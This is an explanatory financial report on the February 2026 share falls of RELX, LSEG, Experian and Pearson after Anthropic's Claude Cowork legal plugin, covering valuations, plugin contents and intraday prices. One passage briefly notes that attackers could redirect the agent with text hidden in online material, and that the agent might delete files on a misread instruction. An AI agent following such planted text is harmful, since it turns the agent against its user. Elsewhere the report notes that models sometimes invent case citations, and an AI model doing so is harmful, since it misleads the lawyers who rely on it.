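# The fall in RELX, Pearson, LSEG and Experian shares after Anthropic released a legal tool, February 2026

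## What do RELX, LSEG, Experian and Pearson sell, and how were they valued before the fall?

Shares in a group of London-listed companies that sell information and related services fell in early February 2026, after the American company Anthropic released a set of plugins for its AI assistant, Claude. Each plugin was a package of instructions and connections that fitted Claude to one kind of job, and one of them was for company lawyers. According to *AI software sell-off* (Evans, 2026), RELX fell 14 per cent on Tuesday 3 February, London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) 13 per cent and Experian 8 per cent. Pearson fell as well.

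Only RELX has a large legal research business, which brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. LSEG runs markets and sells financial data, Experian keeps credit records, and Pearson earns most of its profit from exams. But much of the four companies' income recurs every year, and until 2025 investors paid a high price for recurring income.

### What the companies sell, and who pays

RELX owns the legal database LexisNexis and the scientific publisher Elsevier. According to RELX's *2025 Annual Report on Form 20-F* (2026), print has shrunk from 64 per cent of revenue to 4 per cent over 25 years, and electronic products now bring in 84 per cent. The largest division, Risk, sells identity checks, fraud detection and insurance data to banks, insurers and governments. Scientific, Technical & Medical sells institutions subscriptions to journals and research databases or, increasingly, charges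 authors to publish instead. Legal, the third-largest division, sells research and analysis tools to law firms, company legal departments, governments and universities. Exhibitions runs trade shows.

Subscriptions make up 54 per cent of RELX's revenue. The rest is transactional, including trade shows and sales that vary with use. Legal grew 9 per cent in 2025 on RELX's own underlying measure, faster than the year before, but it had the lowest adjusted operating margin of the four main divisions, at 23 per cent compared with 37 per cent in Risk. It made £415m of adjusted operating profit, about an eighth of the group's total, on revenue of £1,806m.

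It is hard to tell how much of this depends on proprietary data, meaning information that others cannot lawfully or cheaply reproduce. RELX's accounts split revenue by format and type of payment, not into data and software. Some of its insurance products use contributory databases, which pool records supplied by customers and would be hard for an outsider to rebuild. Other products start from public records or from data that RELX obtains from other information companies, including competitors. The value of those products lies in collecting, checking and linking the material. interactive investor's *Stockwatch* column said RELX held information "almost impossible for AI to poach", but acknowledged that it had done no detailed research on the point.

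The stock exchange that gives LSEG its name was already a modest part of the group when David Schwimmer became chief executive in 2018, according to Semafor's *The Signal Interview*. Schwimmer then turned the company towards data by buying Refinitiv, in a deal agreed in 2019 and completed in 2021. LSEG now gets 44 per cent of its income from Data & Analytics. Banks and other dealing firms are that division's largest group of customers, according to LSEG's *Data and analytics product strategy and monetisation transcript*, and it also sells to asset managers, companies and central banks. Another 39 per cent comes from Markets, which runs trading venues and clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller to protect each if the other defaults. FTSE Russell licenses share indices, and Risk Intelligence screens customers and payments for financial crime.

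LSEG's divisions earn their income in quite different ways. Across the group, 73 per cent of income is recurring. In Data & Analytics the share is 98 per cent, while 59 per cent of Markets income depends on transactions. FTSE Russell earns a third of its revenue from fees linked to the assets in funds that use its indices.

LSEG also comes closest to publishing the split between data and workflow software, the programs in which professionals do their work. Within Data & Analytics, data feeds brought in £1,822m in 2025, analytics £231m, and "Workflows" £1,925m, a little over a fifth of group income. The main workflow product is Workspace, a desktop program to which LSEG had just moved about 350,000 users. The Saxo strategist Charu Chanana pointed out to Evans that many subscriptions to such software use per-seat pricing, a charge for each person with access. LSEG has been moving some large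 customers onto single contracts that cover many products. These contracts made up 16 per cent of the division's subscription value at the end of 2025, up from 9 per cent.

LSEG's data is strong, but LSEG does not own all of it. Markets Media's *LSEG more valuable in an AI world* describes a real-time feed from nearly 600 exchanges and other venues, and a price history covering 100 million instruments over 30 years. A rival could not go back and record those prices. But LSEG also collected £360m of "recoveries" in 2025, mainly fees for other companies' content that it passes on to customers. The investment bank UBS, which thought the group was well defended against AI, conceded that its data was not entirely proprietary.

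Experian is the purest data business of the four. It is the world's largest operator of credit bureaux, which collect records of how people and companies repay their debts and sell them to lenders assessing applications. Thousands of contributors supply the records, and the markets are heavily regulated. Experian's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) attributes 53 per cent of revenue to Financial Services, whose customers include banks, insurers, telephone companies and public bodies. They pay through transactional and fixed-term data contracts and software licences, so a good part of the income rises with the number of checks that lenders run. A further 20 per cent comes from Verticals, which sells vehicle histories to car dealers and lenders, advertising data, and billing and eligibility software to American hospitals. The hospital business is mostly software, though it also uses Experian's data.

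Consumer Services makes up the remaining 27 per cent. More than 215 million people hold free memberships, and Experian earns money from premium subscriptions and from referral fees when a member takes out a loan, card or insurance policy.

Pearson is the least like an information company of the four. Its Assessment & Qualifications division, which made 59 per cent of adjusted operating profit in 2025, runs professional exams, school tests for American states, British qualifications and clinical assessments. Customers mostly pay per exam or under a contract to run a testing programme. Pearson lost the contract for New Jersey's school tests and renewed Maryland's. Virtual Learning runs 41 online schools in 31 American states, and its income depends on enrolment. Higher Education sells course materials, increasingly by digital subscription. Of the two smaller divisions, one teaches and tests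 English and the other sells workplace training.

Pearson's main protection is the difficulty of running secure exams at scale, rather than a store of data. Pearson's *2025 Preliminary Results (Unaudited)* (2026) attributed about 90 per cent of adjusted operating profit to assessments, virtual schools and print, and most of the rest to digital courseware. The company published that split on 27 February, when it had a strong incentive to reassure shareholders about AI, and the 90 per cent figure includes printed textbooks as well as exams. However, the divisional accounts show a similar pattern.

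The table shows the latest full-year figures. LSEG's income excludes recoveries; with them it was £9,346m, according to LSEG's *Preliminary results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Experian reports in US dollars. Its figures come from Experian's *Full-year results FY26* (2026) and include about two months after the fall, because its year ends on 31 March. In early February 2026, the latest full-year revenue Experian had published was $7,523m, for the year to March 2025.

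| Company and financial year | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Underlying growth in revenue | Main divisions by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX, to 31 December 2025 | £9,590m | £3,342m | 7% | Risk £3,485m; Scientific, Technical & Medical £2,714m; Legal £1,806m; Exhibitions £1,186m |
| LSEG, to 31 December 2025 | £8,986m | £3,506m | 7.1% | Data & Analytics £4.0bn; Markets £3.5bn; FTSE Russell £1.0bn; Risk Intelligence £0.6bn |
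| Experian, to 31 March 2026 | $8,445m (about £6.3bn) | $2,407m (about £1.8bn) | 8% | Financial Services $4,463m; Consumer Services $2,257m; Verticals $1,705m |
| Pearson, to 31 December 2025 | £3,577m | £614m | 4% | Assessment & Qualifications £1,604m; Higher Education £775m; Virtual Learning £511m; English Language Learning £405m; Enterprise Learning & Skills £282m |

Each company defines its own adjusted operating profit, which Experian calls Benchmark EBIT. It leaves out items such as the yearly write-down of assets that came with acquisitions. The choice of measure makes the most difference at LSEG, where operating profit under standard accounting rules was £2,127m.

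### Why the shares were expensive

Underlying growth, which LSEG and Experian call organic growth, strips out currency movements, acquisitions and disposals to show how fast the continuing business is growing. Companies define it for themselves, and RELX's version is generous. Its reported revenue rose only 2 per cent in 2025, or £156m, while its underlying growth was 7 per cent, or £586m. The underlying figure excluded £196m lost to currency movements, £91m to disposals and £48m to the timing of trade shows, as well as £14m gained from acquisitions. Under a definition introduced that year, it also excluded a £109m fall in print revenue. Including that fall would reduce underlying growth to roughly 5 per cent. RELX was winding print down partly by choice, so there is a case for leaving it out, but the exclusion matters when comparing the four companies' growth rates.

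An earnings multiple is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. RELX bought back its own shares during 2025 at an average of 3,797p, about 30 times its adjusted earnings of 128.5p a share. Experian's high of £40.88 (FTSE Russell, 2026) was also about 30 times the earnings per share it later reported for the year to March 2026. Pearson's multiple was lower, at 17, based on the £352m it spent buying back about 32 million shares in 2025, or about £11 each.

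Analysts often divide the share price by next year's expected earnings instead, using the consensus forecast, which is the average of the published estimates. A share can fall because the forecast drops or because investors pay a lower multiple of an unchanged forecast. People in the City call a fall in the multiple a derating.

Thirty times earnings is a high price for a company growing at 7 per cent. Whether it is justified depends on how long investors expect the growth to last. A Reuters Breakingviews column on Stockopedia explains the usual valuation method. Investors add up the cash they expect the company to produce over the next several years, then add a terminal value, which is what all its later earnings are worth today. In the simplest version, all earnings go to shareholders and grow for ever at a rate g, and investors require a return of r. The fair multiple of next year's earnings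 is then 1 / (r − g).

If, for illustration, the discount rate r is 8 per cent and the growth rate g is 4.5 per cent, the multiple is about 29, and about 72 per cent of the value comes from earnings more than ten years away. If g falls to 3 per cent, the multiple drops to 20 and the shares lose 30 per cent, even though next year's profit is unchanged.

Steady subscriptions made a high growth rate, g, believable. Customers who renew each year make next year's revenue easy to forecast, and a product built into daily work is hard to replace. The companies' records also supported a high g. Experian's chair, Mike Rogers, wrote that it had grown organically in each of the past twenty years, including during the pandemic. RELX had kept its customers and margins as it moved from print to digital. Buybacks added a little to growth in earnings per share. RELX's adjusted net profit rose 5 per cent in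 2025, but its earnings per share rose 7 per cent because there were fewer shares.

### The change of opinion before February 2026

RELX beat the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest companies, in 13 of the 14 years before 2025. For part of that time AI was a reason to buy the shares, on the theory that companies with good data would charge more for it once AI made it easier to use. RELX's shares roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 while it launched AI services for lawyers and doctors, according to The Motley Fool's *What on earth’s going on with RELX shares?* (2026). Its chief executive, Erik Engstrom, still described AI in RELX's *2025 Results* (2026) as "a key driver of our business for well over a decade". LSEG gained a similar endorsement when Microsoft took a 4 per cent stake in it in December 2022.

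RELX already had doubters before the fall. In 2025 the investment platform interactive investor reported that Bank of America still regarded the company as the "AI winner", with a price target of 4,900p. The bank recalled that the shares had also fallen on worries about AI in 2023, then recovered by 30 per cent from their low. Investors who bought during that dip did well, which may be why so many analysts treated the next one as an opportunity.

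RELX shares first passed 4,000p in February 2025 and were above that level again in May. Their earnings multiple peaked at around 31, according to Quilter's *Relx derating looks overdone as AI-driven growth continues*. Powell (2025) reported in *AI buzz provides a big wake-up call* that by October the shares had fallen about 15 per cent in six months and their multiple of expected earnings had dropped from about 30 to 25. Powell attributed the selling to uncertainty over whether generative AI would upend RELX's core business.

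The same worry contributed to the fall in LSEG's shares, though Evans also listed a weaker dollar and a switch by investors into European banks. The shares lost more than 40 per cent in the year to 4 February 2026 with no material change in the consensus forecast, so almost all of the loss was derating. Experian's shares had also fallen by the end of 2025, when the FTSE Russell figures imply a price of about £33.60, some 18 per cent below their high.

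Nick Train, whose Finsbury Growth & Income trust held more than a fifth of its money in RELX and LSEG, told investors that many people evidently believed AI would disintermediate the two companies, meaning that another product would come between them and their customers. Train disagreed and saw the lower prices as an opportunity, but he wanted more proof, perhaps faster revenue growth in 2026.

RELX shares recovered briefly in January, climbing from about 2,995p to 3,210p by the 12th after a broker's upgrade, according to AskTraders. That day Citi began covering the shares with a neutral rating, citing uncertainty over AI. The shares then fell again. RELX traded at 2,153p on 4 February, and reversing the previous day's 14 per cent fall gives a price somewhere above 2,500p on Monday 2 February. A Reuters report on Stockopedia, written during the sell-off, put the shares more than 45 per cent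 below their peak, which suggests that they had lost well over a third of their value before Tuesday 3 February. Reversing LSEG's fall in the same way gives a price of around 8,000p on the Monday, some 30 per cent down on the year. Both companies were valued that day at about 20 times the earnings they were about to report for 2025.

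## What did Anthropic release, and what could it do?

Anthropic released the legal tool on Friday 30 January 2026, four days before the shares fell sharply. It was one of 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, a desktop program that Anthropic had launched on 12 January. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) both give the 30 January date. Some accounts place the release in February, probably because the plugin and the share falls were often reported together. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown*, for example, covered both in one article on 3 February.

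### Cowork and the 11 plugins

Cowork is an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks with files and software, rather than only answering questions. The user gives Claude access to a folder on their computer and sets it a task. Claude then plans the work and reads, edits and creates files to complete it. The examples in Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) include turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses and drafting a report from scattered notes. Anthropic built Cowork on the same foundations as Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The company warned users that Claude might delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could try to redirect it with text hidden in online material.

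According to *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026), Cowork at first ran only on Apple's macOS and only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 16 January and to business plans on 23 January. The Windows version didn't arrive until 10 February, so when the shares fell on 3 February, a legal department with Windows computers could run the new plugin only through Claude Code.

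According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*, a plugin can have four kinds of component. Skills are instructions that Claude follows when they are relevant to a task. Commands are shortcuts that start a set routine. Connectors, built on an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), let Claude read another company's data or use its tools. Sub-agents handle parts of a job that Claude delegates to them.

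Anthropic published all 11 plugins as open source, so anyone could read, copy and change them. Its own staff had built and used them, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*. Besides the legal plugin, there were plugins for sales, marketing, finance, data analysis, customer support, product management and biology research. The other three were for personal productivity, searching a company's documents and creating new plugins. The finance plugin was for analysing accounts and building financial models. The biology plugin searched scientific literature, a function similar to that of the research databases of RELX's Elsevier.

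The plugins did not involve a new AI model. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) that Anthropic had presented them as a fairly minor product update. But the company had large ambitions for them. Scott White, its head of product for enterprise, told Axios that customers could "delegate entire projects" to Claude.

### How the legal plugin works

The legal plugin is a folder of text files. The instructions are in plain English, and the main skill, for reviewing contracts, takes up 10.6 kilobytes, or a few printed pages. Claude does the reading and writing. According to the repository page for Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the intended users are lawyers inside companies, including those who negotiate commercial contracts or handle privacy law. They have five commands:

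- `/review-contract` compares a contract with the company's preferred terms and proposes changes.
- `/triage-nda` sorts non-disclosure agreements into those ready for signature, those with particular points for a lawyer to check, and those that need a full review.
- `/vendor-check` looks through the company's systems for existing agreements with a supplier and their expiry dates.
- `/brief` writes a morning summary, a research note on a legal question or a quick briefing on an incident.
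- `/respond` fills in a standard reply, for instance to a person who has asked what data the company holds about them.

Six skills support the commands. They cover contract review, non-disclosure agreements, privacy compliance, standard replies, risk assessment and preparation for meetings.

The plugin came with connectors already set up for Slack (messages), Box and Egnyte (file storage), Atlassian (project tracking) and Microsoft 365 (email and documents). All of these hold the customer's own material. If a system is not connected, Claude notes the gap and suggests that the user check by hand. A clean result from `/vendor-check` is therefore unreliable if the old contracts exist only on paper.

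### A worked example

Contract review depends on a playbook, a company's written list of the terms it prefers, those it can accept and those a senior lawyer must see. Anthropic published a sample playbook that companies can save and adapt. Its standard position is to cap each side's liability to the other at 12 months of fees. A cap of 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap goes to someone senior.

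Suppose a supplier sends over a draft software contract at £10,000 a month, with no limit on what either side could owe the other. The customer's lawyer types `/review-contract` and uploads the draft. Claude asks which side the lawyer is on, when the deal has to close and whether any points matter most. The instructions in Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill* require it to read the whole contract before flagging anything, because one clause can soften the effect of another. It then compares each important clause with the playbook and gives it a green, yellow or red flag. For the liability clause, the flag would depend on the cap:

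| Cap in the supplier's draft | Amount at £10,000 a month | Flag | What Claude does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months of fees | £180,000 | Green | Notes the difference and recommends no negotiation |
| 6 months of fees | £60,000 | Yellow | Proposes new wording and a fallback, and estimates the effect of accepting the clause as it stands |
| No cap | Unlimited | Red | Explains the risk, proposes standard wording, estimates the exposure and recommends who should review it |

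The 18-month cap is green because a customer usually gains from a higher limit on what the supplier might owe. A supplier could see the same clause as a problem, so Claude's review has to take into account which party it is for.

The draft in the example has no cap, so Claude gives the clause a red flag. It then writes a redline, a marked change to the contract that the lawyer can send back. Anthropic supplies no model clause, so Claude chooses the wording itself. It might propose: "Neither party will owe the other more than the fees paid or payable in the 12 months before the claim." It also quotes the existing clause and explains the change in a sentence or two that the lawyer can show the supplier.

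Claude also ranks the change by importance. Uncapped liability is on Anthropic's list of "must-haves", so the company should not sign without a cap unless someone senior approves. If the supplier refused a 12-month cap, the playbook would let the lawyer agree to one of up to 24 months, or £240,000.

This is useful but fairly ordinary legal work, and much of the judgement is already in the playbook. Before the plugin existed, a careful user could have pasted a contract and a list of preferred terms into Claude. The plugin saves the user from writing the instructions and makes the reviews more consistent. If a company has no playbook, Claude can help write one or review the contract against general commercial standards, in which case it has to state that it used those standards. The sample terms reflect American law, and Anthropic tells companies outside the United States to rewrite them before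 relying on the results.

Anthropic also warned that the plugin "does not provide legal advice" and that licensed lawyers should review its analysis before anyone relies on it for a legal decision. The same warning appears on the product page (Anthropic's *Legal*) and in the instructions Claude receives. Neither the product page nor the repository page gives an error rate, so buyers in February had no published figure for how often the plugin missed a bad clause.

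### What the release did not contain

The January plugins did not include a database of case law, a feed of market prices, credit files or examinations. The finance plugin could build a model from figures the user supplied, but it had no price history like LSEG's.

The legal plugin's `/brief` command, which produced research notes on legal questions, was its closest feature to LexisNexis. But none of the preconfigured connectors gave access to a collection of judgments. Claude could draw on its training, the company's own files and whatever it found on the web. That may be enough for a first look at a question, but it is a weak basis for citing cases, since AI models sometimes invent them. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, a customer guide published later in the year, lists invented citations among the problems teams should expect to find when testing Claude.

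Legal IT Insider thought the release mattered mainly because Anthropic, which had supplied models to other software makers, was now offering lawyers software to work in. The research firm Gartner, quoted by Nolan, called Cowork and its plugins "potential disruptors for task-level knowledge work" but did not think they could replace the software that runs a business's critical operations. Both views fit the plugin's contents, since it performed a task that companies otherwise do by hand or with specialist software, and it needed other companies' systems to hold the documents.

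### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic replaced its best model with Claude Opus 4.6 on Thursday 5 February, two days after the fall, so anyone using the legal plugin could now run the same instructions on a stronger system. Anthropic reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the new model beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 190 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks in finance, law and other fields. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a lead of that size means winning about three comparisons in four. The new model led OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring model from another company, by 144 points, which means winning about seven in ten.

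Opus 4.6 could also take in up to a million tokens at once (very roughly 750,000 words), although Anthropic at first offered this only on its platform for developers. In a test that involved finding eight passages hidden in a text of about that length, it scored 76 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model. This matters for legal and financial work, which often involves finding the important sentence in a long document.

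Harvey (2026), a company that sells AI tools to law firms, reported that Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 per cent on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own set of legal tasks, higher than any earlier Claude model. Harvey offers Claude to its customers, so it had some interest in a good result. The score also does not show how the model would handle a particular company's contracts.

The launch of Opus 4.6 was more directly relevant to financial information than the legal plugin had been. Anthropic promoted the model for screening investments and gathering data for due diligence, and shares in several American data companies fell, as Nolan reported. When it was released, the model ranked second of 156 on the index in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, but it has since dropped to 42nd of 248.

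### The briefing of 24 February

At an online event for business customers on 24 February, Anthropic announced a second group of plugins. They covered human resources, design, engineering, operations and several financial jobs, including investment banking, equity research and wealth management. Companies could also set up private catalogues of plugins and control which ones their staff used, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says Claude Code transformed programming*. In January, each user had kept plugins on one machine, which made them awkward for a large legal or finance department to manage.

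This time Anthropic had worked with the companies that investors thought it might displace. Allwork.Space's *Anthropic Pushes AI Deeper Into White-Collar Work With 10 New Enterprise Plug-Ins* (2026) named LSEG and the financial data company FactSet among the partners, and shares in some of the partners rose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Beyond Chat Into Enterprise Workflows* listed LSEG, S&P Global, MSCI and FactSet among the connectors. The connectors therefore gave Claude access to market data from the companies that own or license it, which the January plugins had not done.

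An outside company that supplies data through a connector still runs the service and may require a separate account or paid plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The company can keep charging for its data, but its customers may now read the figures in Claude instead of in the company's own program.

Anthropic also had new legal partners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) described its links to those three companies and noted that Anthropic was signalling to investors that it would work alongside existing software.

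### Claude for Legal

Anthropic released a larger set of legal tools, Claude for Legal, on 12 May 2026. It has 12 plugins and more than 20 connectors, and the plugins go well beyond the general contract review of the first release, according to LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal, Releasing More Than 20 Connectors* (2026). Nine plugins cover areas of practice, including employment, privacy, intellectual property and litigation. The corporate plugin can search hundreds of agreements for problems before a takeover and track what remains to be done before the deal closes. The litigation plugin builds chronologies and drafts court briefs. Of the other three plugins, one is for law students, one is for university legal clinics, and one finds and checks skills that other people have written.

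The new plugins are also easier to set up. In January, a company had to write its playbook into a settings file. Setup for each new plugin begins with questions about the team's preferred terms, how much risk it will accept and who should approve what, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal Arrives and the Legal AI Stack Gets Re-Segmented Overnight*.

Case law, the most important addition, comes partly from CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Users can ask Claude to find recent judgments on a point of law, check every citation in a draft or alert them when the US Supreme Court cites a particular case, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude* (2026). Lawyers have long paid research services for these jobs.

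Another source is Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters database that competes with LexisNexis. ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* reported that Claude can also connect to Thomson Reuters' Practical Law guides and CoCounsel assistant. CoCounsel runs on Claude, and Fortune (2026) noted that Thomson Reuters supplies data to Anthropic's product while selling AI products that compete with it. LexisNexis announced on 13 May that it was building Claude's legal plugins into its own research platform (LexisNexis, 2026).

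Anthropic told Fortune that legal work had become the leading job function among Cowork's heaviest users. Its customer guide reports that its own lawyers cut the time to draft a privacy impact assessment, a review of how a project will use personal data, from about two hours to 30 minutes, and the time to mark up a contract from hours to minutes. These figures come from the seller and leave out mistakes, so they are better evidence of speed than of quality. Anthropic expects lawyers to approve the output, and it advises against trying Claude first on novel or high-stakes matters without strong human review.

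The published connector lists from February and May include none for consumer credit files or running exams. A lender cannot use these plugins to look up an applicant's record at Experian. The law-student plugin can set practice questions for the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, but it cannot give the actual exam or award a pass.

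## How far did the four shares fall in February 2026?

RELX shares closed down 14.4 per cent on Tuesday 3 February 2026, LSEG 12.8 per cent, Pearson 7.7 per cent and Experian 6.8 per cent. Much of the press coverage gave smaller falls, often 11 per cent for RELX and 4 per cent for Pearson, which were accurate at lunchtime, before the shares dropped much further in the afternoon. RELX and Experian reached even lower prices over the next ten days. By the end of February, LSEG was well above its price on Monday 2 February and the other three were close to theirs.

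### Tuesday 3 February, hour by hour

A share's closing price is its official last price of the day, which the London Stock Exchange sets in a short auction after 4.30pm. A midday reading is a price taken while trading is still under way. Which one a reporter uses makes little difference on a quiet day, but it made a large difference on 3 February.

RELX's share price is the easiest of the four to follow, because the company was buying back its own shares that day and published the time and price of every purchase. RELX's *Transactions in own shares* (2026) lists purchases from just after 8am to 4.14pm. The table shows a selection of them, with the closing price from Alliance News' *Late market roundup*.

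| Time (GMT) | RELX share price | Fall from Monday's close of 2,585p |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 2,563p | 0.9% |
| 09:00 | 2,495p | 3.5% |
| 10:01 | 2,437p | 5.7% |
| 11:00 | 2,339p | 9.5% |
| 12:27 | 2,303p | 10.9% |
| 13:20 | 2,227p | 13.8% |
| 14:45 | 2,145p | 17.0% |
| 15:51 | 2,219p | 14.2% |
| 16:11 | 2,148p | 16.9% |
| Close | 2,214p | 14.4% |

The shares started only 22p lower and fell through the morning, with the steepest losses between 10am and 11am. Shares often drop more suddenly at the opening when a company has published bad news overnight. After a pause around noon they fell again. At 2.45pm, 15 minutes after New York opened, RELX paid 2,145p, its lowest purchase price. Within five minutes it was paying 2,210p. The shares fell again soon after 4pm, to 2,148p, and then recovered 66p by the close.

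RELX bought about £8.7m of its own shares during the day, at an average price of 2,336p. By the evening those shares were worth about 5 per cent less than it had paid.

There is no such record for the other three, but midday reports show that they fell at different times. Sharecast News' *London midday* (2026), published at 11.59am, reported LSEG down 5.1 per cent. By 12.30pm it was down 7.3 per cent, according to Sharecast News' *Relx, Pearson and Informa slide as Anthropic launches AI legal tool* (2026). LSEG lost more in the afternoon than in the morning. Pearson was down about 4 per cent at both times and closed down nearly twice as much. Almost all of Experian's fall came before noon.

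The next table shows the noon and closing prices. Each percentage is the fall in pence divided by Monday's closing price. For RELX, that is 371 divided by 2,585.

| Share | Close, 2 February | Around noon, 3 February | Close, 3 February | Fall in pence | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,318p (down 10.3%) | 2,214p | 371p | 14.4% |
| LSEG | 8,234p | 7,814p (down 5.1%) | 7,180p | 1,054p | 12.8% |
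| Pearson | 969.6p | 929.2p (down 4.2%) | 894.6p | 75p | 7.7% |
| Experian | 2,740p | 2,565p (down 6.4%) | 2,555p | 185p | 6.8% |

RELX's shareholders lost £6.74bn, about twice the company's adjusted operating profit for 2025. This is the fall of 371p a share multiplied by the 1,816,634,182 shares that RELX had in issue after its purchases that day, excluding those it holds itself. The company's market value fell from just under £47bn to just over £40bn. RELX's *Total Voting Rights* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 1,818,062,651 shares for 30 January, which would make the loss £6.75bn. The time of day matters much more than the share count, since the loss was only about £5.1bn at the 12.27pm price.

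### Why the FTSE 100 barely moved

The FTSE 100 closed down 0.3 per cent, at 10,314.59. It had reached a record high of 10,373.28 earlier in the day, Lakshmi reported for Reuters in *FTSE 100 retreats from record high as tech selloff offsets gains*. The index weights companies by market value, so large gains in one industry can offset large losses in another. That day the gains came from mining. Anglo American rose 7.3 per cent, Fresnillo 6.4 per cent and Antofagasta 6.3 per cent.

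Mining shares rose for separate reasons. The previous Friday, President Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to chair the US Federal Reserve, and gold and silver had fallen heavily. On Tuesday buyers returned and gold rose by about $275 an ounce, or nearly 6 per cent. Without that recovery, the sell-off would have had a more visible effect on the FTSE 100.

The losses were concentrated in companies that sell data and software. Lakshmi reported an 11.8 per cent fall in the London market's technology index. Sage, which sells accounting software, lost 6.5 per cent, and comparable companies listed in Amsterdam and Toronto fell too. Nick Train's Finsbury Growth & Income trust, which has large holdings in RELX and LSEG, was down 3.6 per cent by noon.

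### Why reports of the fall disagree

Sources disagree mainly because some quoted midday figures. City AM's *Anthropic’s new AI legal tool wipes billions off European data stocks* reported that RELX had fallen close to 11 per cent, Pearson around 4 per cent, and LSEG and Experian more than 7 per cent each. It gave no time for these figures, but they are close to Sharecast's for 12.30pm. The first version of the Guardian's article also used midday figures, which the newspaper later updated. Other writers kept quoting the early figures, which are particularly misleading for Pearson because they show only about half of its fall.

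Reports written at the end of the day also differ, though by less. Lakshmi gave RELX's fall as 15 per cent and LSEG's as 12.7 per cent. RELX's closing price gives a fall of 14.4 per cent, which rounds to 14. A price of 2,210p, only 4p lower, would give a fall that rounds to 15, so Reuters may have taken the price just before the close.

Experian's fall is the hardest to establish. Alliance News put it at 8.3 per cent in the text of its closing report, but the price list at the end showed Experian down 185p at 2,555p, a fall of 6.8 per cent. Evans also put the fall at 8 per cent, which would have required a close of around 2,515p.

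The pence figures are probably more reliable. Sharecast's noon price and percentage imply the same Monday close of 2,740p, so the starting price is sound. The closing price also fits Wednesday's trading, when Experian ended at 2,546p after what Evans described as further losses during the day. If the previous close had been 2,515p, the shares would have risen on Wednesday.

Alliance's text and price list differed again on Thursday 5 February. The text gave gains of 5.5 per cent for LSEG and 2.3 per cent for RELX, but the closing prices work out at 5.8 and 2.9 per cent. The reporters probably wrote the text shortly before the final prices arrived. Where the two differ, the percentages below come from the prices.

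### From 4 to 11 February

The next table gives closing prices for RELX, LSEG and Experian on selected days. Some are worked back from the following day's change. Pearson is missing because the daily market reports list only the day's biggest movers, and it was rarely among them.

| Close on | RELX | LSEG | Experian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 2,585p | 8,234p | 2,740p |
| 3 February | 2,214p | 7,180p | 2,555p |
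| 4 February | 2,185p | 7,170p | 2,546p |
| 5 February | 2,249p | 7,586p | 2,621p |
| 6 February | 2,145p | about 7,500p | 2,499p |
| 12 February | 2,052p | about 7,520p | about 2,408p |
| 25 February | 2,415p | 7,794p | 2,662p |
| 26 February | 2,525p | 8,500p | 2,778p |

RELX, LSEG and Experian fell again on Wednesday 4 February but recovered most of the day's losses by the close. RELX traded at 2,153p at one point and closed at 2,185p, down 1.3 per cent. LSEG lost 10p and Experian 9p.

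On Thursday 5 February the three shares were among the best performers in a falling market. LSEG rose 5.8 per cent, helped by good results from Tradeweb, its majority-owned American operator of electronic markets. Alliance News quoted RBC Capital Markets as saying the results should remind investors of LSEG's "diversified range of high-quality, growing revenue streams". RELX and Experian each gained about 3 per cent without any such news, which suggests that some investors thought Tuesday's fall had gone too far.

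The rally lasted one day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that Thursday, and on Friday 6 February RELX fell 4.6 per cent and Experian 4.7 per cent, although the FTSE 100 rose. RELX closed at 2,145p, matching its lowest price during Tuesday's sell-off. LSEG was down 4.5 per cent soon after the opening (Raitano, 2026, *European data, analytics stocks fall after week of heavy selling*) but recovered to close only 1.1 per cent lower.

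Investors that morning were worried about Anthropic's new model and also, according to Raitano, about the billions that the largest technology companies planned to spend on AI. Amazon had just announced plans to invest $200bn in 2026, and its shares fell 8 per cent.

RELX shares fell sharply for a second time on Wednesday 11 February, the day before the company's annual results. They lost 133p, or 6.2 per cent, and closed at 2,013p, according to Alliance News. That was 22 per cent below their 2 February price of 2,585p, and the company had lost more than £10bn of market value in seven trading days. The shares would have to rise 28 per cent to return to their 2 February price.

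LSEG instead rose about 4 per cent on 11 February, although investors had sold both companies' shares on 3 February.

### RELX's results

RELX published its results on Thursday 12 February. It expected another year of strong growth and planned to spend £2.25bn buying back shares in 2026, up from £1.5bn in 2025. The shares rose 1.8 per cent to 2,049p in early trading, according to Alliance News' *Relx says AI is 'key driver' of business* (2026), but were still 35 per cent lower than a month before and 50 per cent lower than a year before.

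Sources also disagree about that day's close. AJ Bell's *Late market roundup* (2026) had RELX up 3.7 per cent, or 74.65p, at 2,087.65p. The price list in UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* has it up 1.9 per cent at 2,052p. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Sharecast had RELX up 9.99 per cent at 2,257p the next day, which implies a previous close of 2,052p.

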